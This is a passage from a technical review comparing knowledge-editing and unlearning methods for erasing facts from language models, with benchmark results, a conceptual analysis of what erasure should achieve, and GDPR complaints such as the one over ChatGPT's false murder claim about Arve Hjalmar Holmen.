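NEDS lowered the score on target questions by 10 points more than gradient ascent did, and the score on neighbouring questions by 28 points more. The model's score on the target questions was still well over half of what it had been originally. Its scores for general factual accuracy and fluency hardly changed, so the damage was mostly confined to related knowledge.

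Part of this loss may come from the training data. In the RWKU experiment, the examples that NEDS was meant to preserve came from tests of general abilities, not from facts near the target. Protecting more of these nearby facts could reduce the loss, but it would also keep the target derivable if some of them imply it.

Damage can also reach facts that have no logical connection to the erased one. In the Wikidata test, Dahal and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of forgotten and retained questions. After unlearning, the average probability of the right answer was 0.75 for the quarter of retained questions that most resembled the forgotten ones, compared with 0.85 for the quarter that least resembled them. All of these facts were at least four links away in the graph. An editor who uses a knowledge graph to decide which facts to protect can therefore miss some of those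 most at risk.

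## Which methods can carry out which operation

A method that reliably adds or replaces facts may still be unable to erase them. Most studies test only one of these operations, but in their survey, Zhang and colleagues use their KnowEdit benchmark to test eight editing methods on all three in the same model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

### Eight editors on three operations

Zhang and colleagues tested insertion and modification on the recent facts and the false facts about popular subjects from the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. They tested erasure on Sanitation, a set of 80 questions such as the one about John Smith's address, and counted an erasure as successful if the model answered "I don't know."

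AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA. FT-L and FT-M both fine-tune one feed-forward layer. FT-L raises the probability of every token in the new answer at once, using the prediction at a single position. FT-M trains on the answer token by token, as ordinary fine-tuning does. ICE states the new fact in the prompt.

The table gives edit success for each operation, and the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same after the erasures, all in percent:

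| Method | Insertion | Modification | Erasure | Unrelated answers kept after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| MEND | 95.8 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 65.5 |
| MEMIT | 97.1 | 98.1 | 48.8 | 67.5 |
| ROME | 97.2 | 98.6 | 85.0 | 50.3 |
| FT-L | 55.8 | 45.2 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 47.1 |
| ICE | 60.7 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 56.6 |

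SERAC, MEND and AdaLoRA added over 95% of the new facts, but they made the model refuse at most two of the 80 questions about private information. SERAC's scores of 0% and 100% are what an unedited model would get, so its classifier probably never matched these questions to the edits. MEND and FT-L changed most of the model's answers to unrelated questions and still did not teach it to refuse.

ROME produced the most refusals, 68 out of 80, but the model kept only half of its unrelated answers. (The paper's text still gives ROME's figures from before a software correction, 90% and 55.6%.) This damage to unrelated answers is not specific to erasure, since the model kept only 54.8% of them after ROME's insertions and 52.0% after its modifications. Zhang and colleagues cite the damage as a reason for concluding that current editors cannot handle erasure properly.

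Most methods modified facts about as well as they inserted them, though MEND and FT-L did worse at modification and ICE did better. Zhao and Zhu found that replacing a fact takes more training steps. Both findings can hold, because KnowEdit measures only the final result. Modifications that don't concern facts were much harder. When Zhang and colleagues tried to change a model's attitude to a topic such as bananas, no method succeeded in more than 63% of cases.

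The gap between insertion and erasure is less certain than it looks in the table. Each operation has its own dataset, so MEMIT's drop from 97% to 49% could be partly due to differences between the questions. There are 80 erasure questions, so ROME's lead over FT-M is a difference of eight answers. The scoring rule also gives credit for one particular sentence, whether or not the model still stores the address.

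### Editors compared with unlearning methods

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as a special case of editing and directly compares editors with methods designed for unlearning. It gives every editor a refusal as the edit target. The unlearning methods include gradient ascent, preference training and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

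The experiments used two kinds of facts. The model had learned the first kind in pre-training, and these facts came from 217 questions about real authors and the world. It learned the second kind through fine-tuning on PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. The model had to forget 40 of the real facts or 20 of the invented ones.

The measure is ROUGE-1, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply. It should be close to 0 on the forget set and stay high on the retain set. Before any change, Llama 2 scored 0.82 on the real facts and 1.00 on the contracts. These are its scores afterwards:

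| Method | Real facts, forget set | Real facts, retain set | Contracts, forget set | Contracts, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Preference training | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
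| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues combine each pair of numbers into a single score:

1 − forget score + retain score

A perfect erasure would score 2. A model that forgets nothing scores about 1, and so does a model that can no longer answer anything. ROME, MEMIT and gradient ascent on the real facts left the model unable to answer anything. GRACE left most of the answers unchanged.

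On the real facts, AlphaEdit scored 1.61 and WISE 1.48, ahead of gradient difference at 1.32 and preference training at 1.09. The order reversed on the contracts, where preference training scored 1.68 and gradient difference 1.55, ahead of WISE at 1.26 and AlphaEdit at 1.20.

Li and colleagues suggest that models may hold facts from pre-training and fine-tuning in different ways, and that editing methods suit facts from pre-training because researchers designed the methods for them. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

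Another possible explanation is that the invented contracts share a format and much of their wording, so a method that teaches the model to refuse some questions about them may make it refuse the rest. Gradient difference and preference training also use examples from the retain set, which show the model which contracts to keep. The editors had no such examples. AlphaEdit protects a sample of facts from Wikipedia, which would not include invented contracts.

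A further experiment with 40 contract questions to forget partly fits this account. AlphaEdit's score on the retained contracts fell to 0.01, while its score on real-world facts was still 0.73, so the damage was mostly confined to similar questions. But preference training gave the same two scores, even though it had seen examples from the retain set, so its lead in the smaller experiment did not hold here. Gradient difference scored 0.22 on the forget set and 0.80 on the retain set, almost the same as before.

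### Results from other models

The editing methods' advantage on real facts depends on the model and the number of facts to forget. With Mistral, gradient difference scored 0.00 on the forget set and 0.52 on the retain set, while AlphaEdit scored 0.26 and 0.66. Gradient difference therefore had the higher combined score (one minus the forget score, plus the retain score), at 1.52 to AlphaEdit's 1.40. With Llama 2, AlphaEdit led gradient difference, but its lead shrank from about 0.29 to 0.04 when Li and colleagues raised the number of facts to forget from 40 to 80.

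With Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit had the best combined score of the four methods tested, but its forget score was 0.52, meaning that 52% of the words in the correct answers still appeared, compared with 8% for Llama 2. Gradient difference removed almost nothing, with a forget score of 0.97.

The editors AlphaEdit and WISE also removed less than NPO did in the Wikidata test by Dahal and colleagues. When Llama 3 was asked direct questions, its replies lacked 48.7% of the content of the correct answers after AlphaEdit and 32.4% after WISE. Gradient difference removed only 13.4%. The editors also preserved other facts far less well than NPO, scoring 51.4% and 59.1% on the retain set. Li and colleagues did not include NPO in their comparison, so the editors succeeded there partly because the competing methods were weaker.

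*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, repeats the finding that WISE and AlphaEdit are effective unlearning methods, especially for facts from pre-training. This is a fair summary of the Llama 2 results but too broad for the newer models. Lin and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with ZeroUnlearn on CounterFact and found that AlphaEdit can lower the probability of an old answer almost to zero in some settings. The survey describes editing as suppressing behaviour, which agrees with evidence that people can often recover deleted facts.

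### Adapting editors to erasure

Li and colleagues propose two changes that take advantage of using a refusal as the edit target. The first is to the wording of the refusal. A model can get a low ROUGE-1 score by producing strings of odd tokens instead of a polite refusal, as sometimes happened with AlphaEdit. Li and colleagues therefore showed the model three examples before the edit and asked it to write its own refusal for each question. For a question about who wrote Harry Potter, it might write that it has no knowledge of the author, instead of a bare "I don't know".

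Twenty people rated the results from 1 to 5. With tailored refusals, both WISE and AlphaEdit gave responses that were more relevant to the questions and generalised better to rephrased questions. Trustworthiness ratings rose for AlphaEdit and fell slightly for WISE.

The second change, query merging, joins several questions into one text and gives them a single refusal as their target. Merging five questions at a time reduces the number of edits needed to forget 80 facts to 16. ROME and MEMIT otherwise left the model able to answer almost nothing, but merging raised their combined scores to 1.62 and 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit's 1.64 and slightly better than gradient difference's 1.60.

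Merging probably helps because fewer edits do less cumulative damage. It is still surprising that merging works so well with ROME, whose key represents a single subject. Most insertions and modifications can't be merged, because each fact needs its own answer, while any number of erasures can share "I don't know".

The set-up may also have contributed to the failure of ROME and MEMIT before merging. To save computing resources, Li and colleagues used only 1,000 samples to estimate the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect other facts, and they report no overall loss in performance. ROME kept its default setting and also failed, so the number of edits is a more likely cause than the sample size.

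### Nonsense, wrong answers and changes of subject

An editor can also use a target other than a refusal. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared three on TOFU, the dataset about invented authors:

- the word "dummy", which performed better than "I don't know" in the earlier tests of recovery from GPT-J
- a wrong answer in the same style as the right one, such as the title of a book that the author did not write
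- an "avoidant" answer, which admits to having no information about the author and then mentions something else, such as *Pride and Prejudice*

The methods tested were ROME, WISE and IKE. IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt. For each new fact, the examples include the new answer, a rephrased version of the question, and a similar fact that should stay the same.

Their main measure comes closer to the never-taught standard than a count of refusals does. It compares the edited model with a retrained reference model, a version of Llama 2 trained on only 90% of the TOFU questions. For each of the remaining questions, it measures how likely the right answer is relative to wrong ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the distribution of these ratios differs between the two models. A p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting, although it means only that the test found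 no clear difference.

A second measure, utility, combines the model's performance on the retained invented authors, real authors and world facts. The table shows the main results:

| Method | Target | p-value for forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | None | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME | "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| IKE | "dummy" | Below 0.001 | 0.338 |
| IKE | Wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
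| IKE | Avoidant answer | Below 0.001 | 0.452 |
| WISE | Wrong answer | Below 0.001 | 0.603 |
| Gradient difference | None | Below 0.001 | 0.589 |
| Preference training | "I don't know" | Below 0.001 | 0.538 |

Only ROME with "dummy" and IKE with wrong answers passed. None of the unlearning methods did, and gradient ascent reduced utility to zero.

ROME passed by teaching the model to reply "dummy" to 98.5% of the questions it should forget, but its locality was only 31%, and the model's ROUGE score on the retained authors fell to 0.09. With the two longer targets, the edited model produced gibberish, and Hossain and Kagal could not fix this by changing ROME's settings. They attribute the failure to the targets' complexity and the number of edits. The short, meaningless target "dummy" may therefore have worked best with ROME simply because it was easiest to learn.

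IKE probably succeeds with wrong answers because of what the test measures. A model never taught about an author should assign similar probabilities to true and false answers about that author, and promoting a false answer moves the edited model towards this state. "Dummy" and the avoidant answers don't indicate which answer is true, so the right answer can keep its advantage over the wrong ones.

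The edited model wrongly gave science fiction as the genre of an invented author of historical fiction. IKE also works only while its examples are in the prompt.

WISE kept nearly all of the model's utility but did not change its generated text. Hossain and Kagal explain that the software stored the edits in a copy of the weights but generated text from the original weights. In contrast, Li and colleagues' model did generate refusals after WISE edits. Both groups used the EasyEdit toolkit, so the results may differ because of its version or settings. The failure is therefore better evidence about one implementation of WISE than about the method.

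### Erasing everything about a subject

A person may want a model to forget everything about them, not just a single fact such as their address. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) adapts MEMIT to this request. The method, CAE, collects facts about a subject from Wikidata, turns them into prompts and adds paraphrases. It then selects a varied subset, and about 70 prompts were enough for one subject.

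For each prompt *x*ⱼ, CAE searches for a change δⱼ to the model's internal state *h*ⱼ that makes the model reply that the answer is unknown. Separate searches can produce changes that point in different directions, so some facts may survive. CAE therefore minimises

−log P(unknown | *x*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ + δⱼ) + λ‖(*h*ⱼ + δⱼ) − *m*ⱼ‖²

where *m*ⱼ is the average of the edited states for the earlier prompts. The second term keeps the edited states similar, and λ, normally 0.05, sets its weight. A calculation like MEMIT's then spreads the changes over several layers.

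In one respect, this family of methods is better suited to erasing a whole subject than to erasing one fact. All facts about a subject share a key, which makes it harder to remove only Jackie Chan's birthplace but helps when removing every fact about him.

Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 subjects from RWKU, erasing one at a time. The table gives scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. A good result is a low score on the erased subject and a high score on neighbouring facts.

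| Method | Erased subject | Neighbouring facts | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 79.6 | 90.7 | 55.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 68.6 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 63.0 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 74.9 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

The balance is the average of the neighbouring score and 100 minus the score for the erased subject. CAE had the best balance, although the instruction in the prompt removed slightly more knowledge of the erased subject. CAE beat MEMIT by about three points because it removed more of that knowledge, though it also damaged more neighbouring knowledge. With Llama 3.1, CAE's balance was 72.4, only slightly better than NPO's 71.7.

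CAE loses its lead against stronger unlearning methods. In a smaller test on ten subjects, Han and colleagues included versions of NPO with adversarial training, which makes the forgetting more robust. The best version scored 19.5 on the erased subjects and 69.5 on neighbouring facts, while CAE scored 12.9 and 53.5. These scores give a balance of 75.0 for NPO and 70.3 for CAE. CAE therefore offers the best compromise only among the methods in the larger test.

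CAE also removed less when the question had an unusual form. For Llama 3, the score on simple questions fell from 0.72 to 0.09, but the scores on reversed and multiple-choice questions were still 0.30. Han and colleagues report that CAE had particular difficulty when a question did not name the subject, which makes sense because CAE depends on the subject's name to find its keys.

They also erased five subjects one after another. The subjects already erased stayed forgotten, as they report, but the model's knowledge of the remaining subjects deteriorated too. After three people, including Bruce Lee and Jackie Chan, had been erased, the score for a fourth, not yet erased, had fallen from 0.85 to 0.26. If a company handled many erasure requests this way, its model could lose knowledge about people who had never made one.

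### What each family of methods can do

In the table, "shown" means that at least one test found edit success of 90% or more. For erasure, it also means that the model stopped giving the old answer to reworded and reversed questions, without severe damage to its other answers. Erasure has a stricter standard because it fails if someone can get the old answer by rephrasing the question, while an insertion or modification is useful if most people who ask get the new answer. "Partial" means that a method worked on some questions or models but did not meet the standard for "shown".

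| Family | Insertion | Modification | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Shown (FT-M, 100%) | Shown (FT-M, 100%) | Partial (FT-M, 75% refusals) |
| Locate-and-edit | Shown (ROME, 97%) | Shown (ROME, 99%) | Partial (ROME, AlphaEdit, CAE) |
| Learned editor | Shown (MEND, 96%) | Shown (MEND, 97% on ZsRE) | Failed (MEND, no refusals) |
| External memory | Shown (SERAC, 99%) | Shown (SERAC, 100%) | Partial (WISE); failed for SERAC |
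| New fact or examples in the prompt | Partial (ICE, 61%) | Shown (IKE, over 99% on ZsRE) | Partial (ICE, IKE) |
| Unlearning methods | Untested | Partial (NPO, when it restored true answers in RESTOR) | Partial (NPO, gradient difference) |

The entries for insertion and modification cover direct questions and paraphrases, not whether the model can use the new fact. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou et al., 2026) used logical rules from a knowledge graph to work out what else must be true after an edit. With methods such as ROME and fine-tuning, performance on these consequences was up to 24% lower than on the edited facts. For insertion, training on stories about the new fact has narrowed this kind of gap considerably.

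Weight editing can also damage a model's general abilities, even when edit success is high. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared weight editing with a simple system that retrieves the new facts and supplies them with the question. The retrieval system did better in every condition tested, while weight editing consistently harmed core abilities such as reasoning.

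Their explanation starts from the directions in which a layer's output varies. Some vary a lot from one text to another, and others hardly at all. For a direction *k*, they compare the change that an edit causes, *c*ₖ, with the typical size of the output in that direction:

*R*ₖ = √*n* |*c*ₖ| / σₖ

Here *n* is the number of texts in the sample, and σₖ/√*n* is the typical size of the output in direction *k* before the edit. If the output in some direction is usually about 0.001 and an edit changes it by 0.01, *R*ₖ is 10. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit can raise *R*ₖ above 1 in many directions, and they argue that later layers pass on these distortions.

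Small edits can be large relative to the model's normal activity, but this does not show that the affected directions matter, and Ren and colleagues say they do not assume these directions carry meaning. The comparison with retrieval is stronger evidence, and it gives people who want to add or replace facts a good reason to try retrieval first. Retrieval can supply a new prime minister's name without changing the model, but it cannot erase John Smith's address from the weights.

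None of these studies edited a frontier model released in 2026. Most of the comparisons used open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the largest model whose weights researchers changed had 32 billion. Outside researchers can test only prompt-based methods on commercial models whose weights are private. The percentages in the table may therefore not apply to the models that most people use.

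## Why erasure falls between knowledge editing and unlearning

Editing and unlearning methods both only partly erase facts, and researchers disagree about which field erasure belongs to. The choice of field affects what counts as success. An editing method succeeds if the model gives a chosen answer, while an unlearning method succeeds if the model behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. These standards require nearly the same model for some requests but conflict for others.

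### The argument that erasure is editing

When Li and colleagues treat unlearning as a special case of editing, their argument has three steps:

- Editing makes a model give a chosen answer to a question.
- "I don't know" is an answer that an editor can choose.
- A model that gives this answer lacks the fact.

In their notation, f is the model before the change and f′ is the model after it. The old answer to a question x is y, and the answer an editor chooses is y*.

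| Task | Questions covered by the request | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | f′(x) = y* | f′(x) = f(x) |
| Unlearning | f′(x) ≠ y | f′(x) = f(x) |
| Erasure by editing | f′(x) = ∅, a refusal | f′(x) = f(x) |

Erasure by editing requires a model to refuse to answer. A refusal always differs from the old answer, so it also meets the requirement for unlearning. A model that was asked for someone's address and gave a wrong one would meet only the requirement for unlearning.

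Knowledge editing methods have made models refuse to answer, but the claim that a model that refuses lacks the fact is doubtful. Li and colleagues defend it by arguing that an unlearned model should behave as the base model does with data it has never seen, and that models trained to follow instructions typically express ignorance about such data.

This shows at most that a model without the fact would refuse to answer. A model that still has the fact could refuse too. After GPT-J learned to say "I don't know", more than half of the deleted answers could still be recovered from its weights.

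It is also doubtful that a model without the fact would refuse. In the experiments by Hossain and Kagal on invented authors, the retrained reference model had never seen the authors that the other models had to forget. The table shows how many of the right answers' words appeared in each model's replies, and the average probability that each model gave to the right answers:

| Model | Words of the right answers in the replies | Probability of the right answers |
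|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 40.8% | 0.148 |
| Preference training, "I don't know" | 5.3% | 0.848 |
| Gradient difference | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| ROME, "dummy" | 4.1% | 0.012 |
| IKE, wrong answer | 42.4% | 0.386 |

The reference model was never taught the facts, but its replies shared too many words with the right answers to be mostly refusals. It presumably made up answers in the style of those it had learned about other authors. The model trained to say "I don't know" repeated far fewer of the right words, but it assigned the right answers almost six times the probability that the reference model did. Someone who read only the replies would conclude that the model trained to say "I don't know" knew less than the reference model.

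The reference model may be unusual, because its training consisted of confident answers about invented people. An ordinary chat model might refuse more often when it lacks a fact. Even so, the results show that a model can assign a low probability to the right answer without refusing to answer.

Erasure can still be treated as an ordinary edit when a reliable refusal is enough to satisfy the request. This may be the case if people see only the model's replies and nobody tries hard to extract the fact.

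Li and colleagues also state that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining without the chosen data. This ideal can conflict with their requirement that f′(x) ≠ y. A model retrained without one text about Paris would still name Paris as the capital of France, which would violate the requirement.

### The argument that erasure is unlearning

The rival argument is that unlearning the data a model learned a fact from should also remove the fact, because unlearning produces the model that would have resulted from training without that data.

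*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* gives the usual definition. Let D be the training data, D_f the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning method. Then

U(D, D_f, A(D)) ≈ A(D without D_f)

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so the same data can produce different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires that U produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. When someone removes a single example, it requires for any set of models τ that

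Pr(unlearned model is in τ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model is in τ) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. The set τ could contain all models that give John Smith's address as 1234 Oak Street. Suppose that 1% of retrained models would give this address by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearning could produce such a model in at most about 1.1% of runs. The set could equally contain all models whose weights reveal the address to an expert, so this guarantee covers much more than a refusal does.

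Differentially private training can support such a guarantee. It caps the effect of each training example on the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. However, a company has to use it from the start of training, and the noise makes the model less capable. Its protection also weakens for a fact that many documents repeat, because it only limits the effect of single examples. For exact unlearning, a company can split the data into parts and retrain only what depends on the affected part, but according to the survey, this is too expensive for large language models. None of the method families in the survey produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

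Even with a perfect method, the claim that a fact is in a model because of certain data would still be a problem, since the argument depends on a person being able to identify and remove that data.

Removing the influence of a single document can erase an address that appears on only one web page, but not a fact stated in thousands of documents. Suppose 5,000 documents name Paris as the capital of France, and a model learns the fact if it sees at least ten of them. Someone could remove 4,990 of the documents and the model would still learn it, so no single document is responsible for the fact.

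A model can also infer facts that no document states, such as Anna Reed's birthplace, which it could work out from the hospital where she was born. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls such information latent. The paper distinguishes removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of chosen training data, from suppression methods, which act on a trained model's outputs. Suppression methods most often target latent information, because it can appear in outputs that match no training text.

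The argument would hold if the forget set were enlarged to include every document that states or implies the fact, but someone would have to find all those documents, including translations and indirect references. Retraining without them would also remove much else. Most long texts about France make it clear that Paris is the capital, so a model trained without them would learn very little about France. The person making the request would also be choosing data by the fact it conveys, which is how someone editing a model chooses what to change.

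Unlearning researchers often want the model to keep what the remaining data also teaches. *LoTUS* (2025), a study of image classifiers, defines unlearning as eliminating the information specific to the forget set while retaining what the model also learned from the rest of the training data. For example, a model that unlearns a few pictures of cats should still recognise cats. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that common gradient methods also erase knowledge that the retained data supports, and calls this failure over-erasure. But someone who wants to erase a fact wants the model to lose it even if the retained data supports it.

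### The case against merging the fields

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, name three differences between model editing and unlearning. Editing redirects a question to a given answer, while unlearning removes the connection without supplying a substitute. Editing usually concerns single facts, but unlearning may cover broad concepts whose parts are entangled with other knowledge. Editing works on triples, whereas unlearning may have to handle whole paragraphs without that structure. They conclude that these differences make it hard to transfer editing methods directly to unlearning.

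Without a substitute answer, a method that only pushes the model away from the old one has no natural stopping point, whereas an editing method can stop once the model gives the new answer. Fang and colleagues say that this makes unlearning more likely to damage a model's other abilities.

By these criteria, erasing John Smith's address belongs to neither field. It resembles unlearning because no other address should replace the erased one. It resembles editing in the other two respects, because the address is a single fact and is easily written as a triple. The argument against merging the two fields is therefore strong when the target is a novel or a whole area of science, but much weaker when it is an individual fact.

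Knowledge editing and unlearning overlap more in their techniques than in their goals. The KUDA method uses causal tracing to find feed-forward layers that store knowledge. It then changes the weights to move the model's internal representations of the unwanted texts away from the originals. To protect other knowledge, it filters these changes with a relaxed version of the kind of projection AlphaEdit uses. Knowledge editing already used both tracing and projection, so the main new element is an objective with no target answer.

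Fang and colleagues define unlearning as successful when the model behaves like one retrained on the retain set, which they call the "golden baseline". However, when they tried to recover the forgotten material, they counted accuracy below the retrained model's as a point in KUDA's favour. By their definition this overshoots, because the unlearned model should match the baseline. Lower accuracy is better only if the goal is to prevent recovery, which is a different standard.

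Surveys also differ on where the boundary between editing and unlearning lies. In a 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues compare six techniques in a table. They mark unlearning with a minus because it reduces or removes abilities, and editing with both a plus and a minus because it can add as well as remove them. Fine-tuning, retrieval and continual learning get only a plus. They also write that editing "goes beyond unlearning" by refining or erasing what a model has learned. On this view, erasure is the part of editing that overlaps with unlearning.

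*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reverses the relation, listing editing as one family of unlearning methods. Both classifications can be useful, because the earlier survey sorts techniques by their effect on a model and the later one collects the tools people have used for a single goal. Neither classification specifies what erasure should achieve, since a minus sign could describe either a model that refuses to give an address or one that never learned it.

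### Four requests

Suppose first that John Smith's address appears on one web page, and he wants it erased from a model. An editor would teach the model to refuse to give the address, while unlearning the page would leave the model able only to guess it. Either method should stop the model from giving the address. But if the page also lists the opening hours of Smith's shop, unlearning would remove those too unless another page repeats them, while an edit should leave them alone. Smith probably wants to remove only the address and to be assured that nobody can recover it.

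The opposite problem arises when a publisher withdraws a geography textbook. The book states that Paris is the capital of France, but so do thousands of other texts. A model retrained without the book would still answer "Paris", as it should. Erasing every fact in the textbook would make the model worse without giving the publisher anything it asked for, so a request about data can't be treated as a list of facts to erase.

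The model itself may be the source of a false claim about a living person. When the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduces the text from the later complaint, including an invented 21-year prison sentence. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, the answer also contained accurate details, such as his hometown, and it is unclear how the false ones arose.

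If no training text contains such a claim, there is nothing to put in the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* makes the same point about invented claims in general. Retraining on the same data could reproduce the claim about Holmen, so the model would meet the unlearning standard while still defaming him. Unlearning the pages that do mention him could make the problem worse, because a model with less information about him would have more to invent.

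Editing does not require knowing where the claim came from. The edited model might output that it has no information about any conviction. But editing the answer to one question would not necessarily stop the model from generating a false claim about a different crime when someone asks about Holmen's past in other words. Holmen would want no false accusations of any kind, so his request also covers more than a single triple.

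The last request comes from a novelist who wants a model to stop reproducing a book. One test in the MUSE benchmark, which Fang and colleagues use for KUDA, gives a model the start of a passage and measures how much of the original it reproduces. A 100,000-word novel contains 2,000 separate 50-word passages, and a prompt could begin at any word. A knowledge-editing method could pair each opening with a refusal, but that would be an awkward way to represent a book.

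Unlearning fits better because the book is a natural unit of data. A model retrained without it would still learn the plot from reviews and could complete famous lines quoted in other texts. The novelist may not object to that. If the complaint is about long copied passages, the model can keep the names of the characters and the author.

| Request | With a refusal as the standard | With retraining as the standard | What the request needs |
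|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an address found on one page | "I don't know" | At most a guess | No way to recover the address |
| Withdraw one textbook that names a capital | "I don't know" | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| Stop an invented claim about a person | "I don't know" | Possibly the same claim | No false accusation |
| Remove the text of a novel | A refusal for every passage | Plot and famous lines remain | No long copied passages |

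The requests also differ in how much protection they need. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes three levels: the model stops producing the information under ordinary prompting, the information becomes weaker in the model's internal representations, or the model becomes equivalent to a retrained one. The survey considers the lowest level enough for copyrighted text, because a rights holder shows copying through the model's output. For memorised personal data and invented claims, it requires at least the middle level.

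This ranking is reasonable for a model that people can use only through a company's service. If the company releases the weights, someone could undo the suppression of a novel too.

### How the three tasks differ

| | Knowledge editing | Erasure | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes | An old answer | A fact, however many texts state it | The influence of chosen training data |
| End state | A chosen answer, with the rest unchanged | No usable trace of the fact and no substitute | The model that training without the data would have given |
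| Proof of success | The new answer to direct questions and paraphrases | Failed attempts to recover the fact, compared with a model that never learned it | A match with a retrained reference model, or a mathematical guarantee |
| Assumed adversary | Usually none | Someone who wants the fact | Someone who tries to detect whether the data was in training |

Erasure targets individual facts, as editing does, but its intended result is closer to that of unlearning, so neither field's tests suit it. A model that refuses to state a fact may still store it, and a model retrained without certain texts may have learned the fact from other texts.

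Erasure also differs from unlearning in the adversary it must withstand. Membership inference, which means detecting whether a particular text was in the training data, is a suitable test for unlearning. But someone looking for an erased fact, such as Smith's address, may not care which page the model learned it from.

Zhang and colleagues write that changes to a model's weights "cannot be circumvented", even by a user with access to the weights. Researchers later recovered old answers from edited weights, which contradicts this claim, at least when the purpose of the edit is to hide a fact. Unlearning methods have the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites tests on hazardous knowledge in which 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights carried the entire effect of unlearning. Removing those weights restored at least 10 percentage points of performance with every method tested.

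### Rectification and erasure in European law

European law also treats changing information and removing it as separate requests. The European Data Protection Board's case register lists the right to rectification under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and the right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", under Article 17.

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. A correction usually corresponds to a modification, and a completion to an insertion. Article 17 corresponds to erasure, but it applies only on certain grounds, such as when a company no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. Li and colleagues say the right to be forgotten covers the "deletion or modification" of personal data, which merges the two articles.

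The law protects information about a person, which is closer to a fact than to a training document. A person who wants an address erased does not have to show which web page the model learned it from. The GDPR's general accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), also requires companies to take reasonable steps to erase or rectify inaccurate personal data. If a model makes a false claim about someone, erasing or correcting it could be a suitable remedy.

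The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, has used these rules against OpenAI twice. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT's invented information broke the GDPR in several ways (Fortune, 2024). The complainant was a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI reportedly replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

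The complainant wanted one fact changed, and the remedy on offer would have removed many.

In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint with the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Holmen. The complaint cites the principle of accuracy as its legal basis, so it does not depend on finding a training text that contained the accusation. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models. An updated model may well have stopped making the claim, but that alone doesn't rule out the same claim, or a similar one, in answer to another question.

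In a separate dispute, OpenAI described in more detail what it can do. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how the regulator settled a complaint from a person in the Netherlands who had asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets. OpenAI said that its training data has no index linking information to individuals. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It found no instance of the complainant's address. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

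This was a request for access rather than erasure, but it shows a basic difficulty with the unlearning standard. A company that cannot find all the texts about a person cannot define the forget set, so nobody can say which retrained model should be the reference. Knowledge editing requires only the fact itself. Filtering future training data achieves removal for later models, as far as the search finds the relevant texts, but it leaves the current model unchanged.

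The complainant was dissatisfied with part of OpenAI's answer but did not reply when the regulator asked about the final outcome, so the regulator treated the complaint as withdrawn. The settlement therefore set no rule about what information must be erased from a model.

### The legal position in 2026

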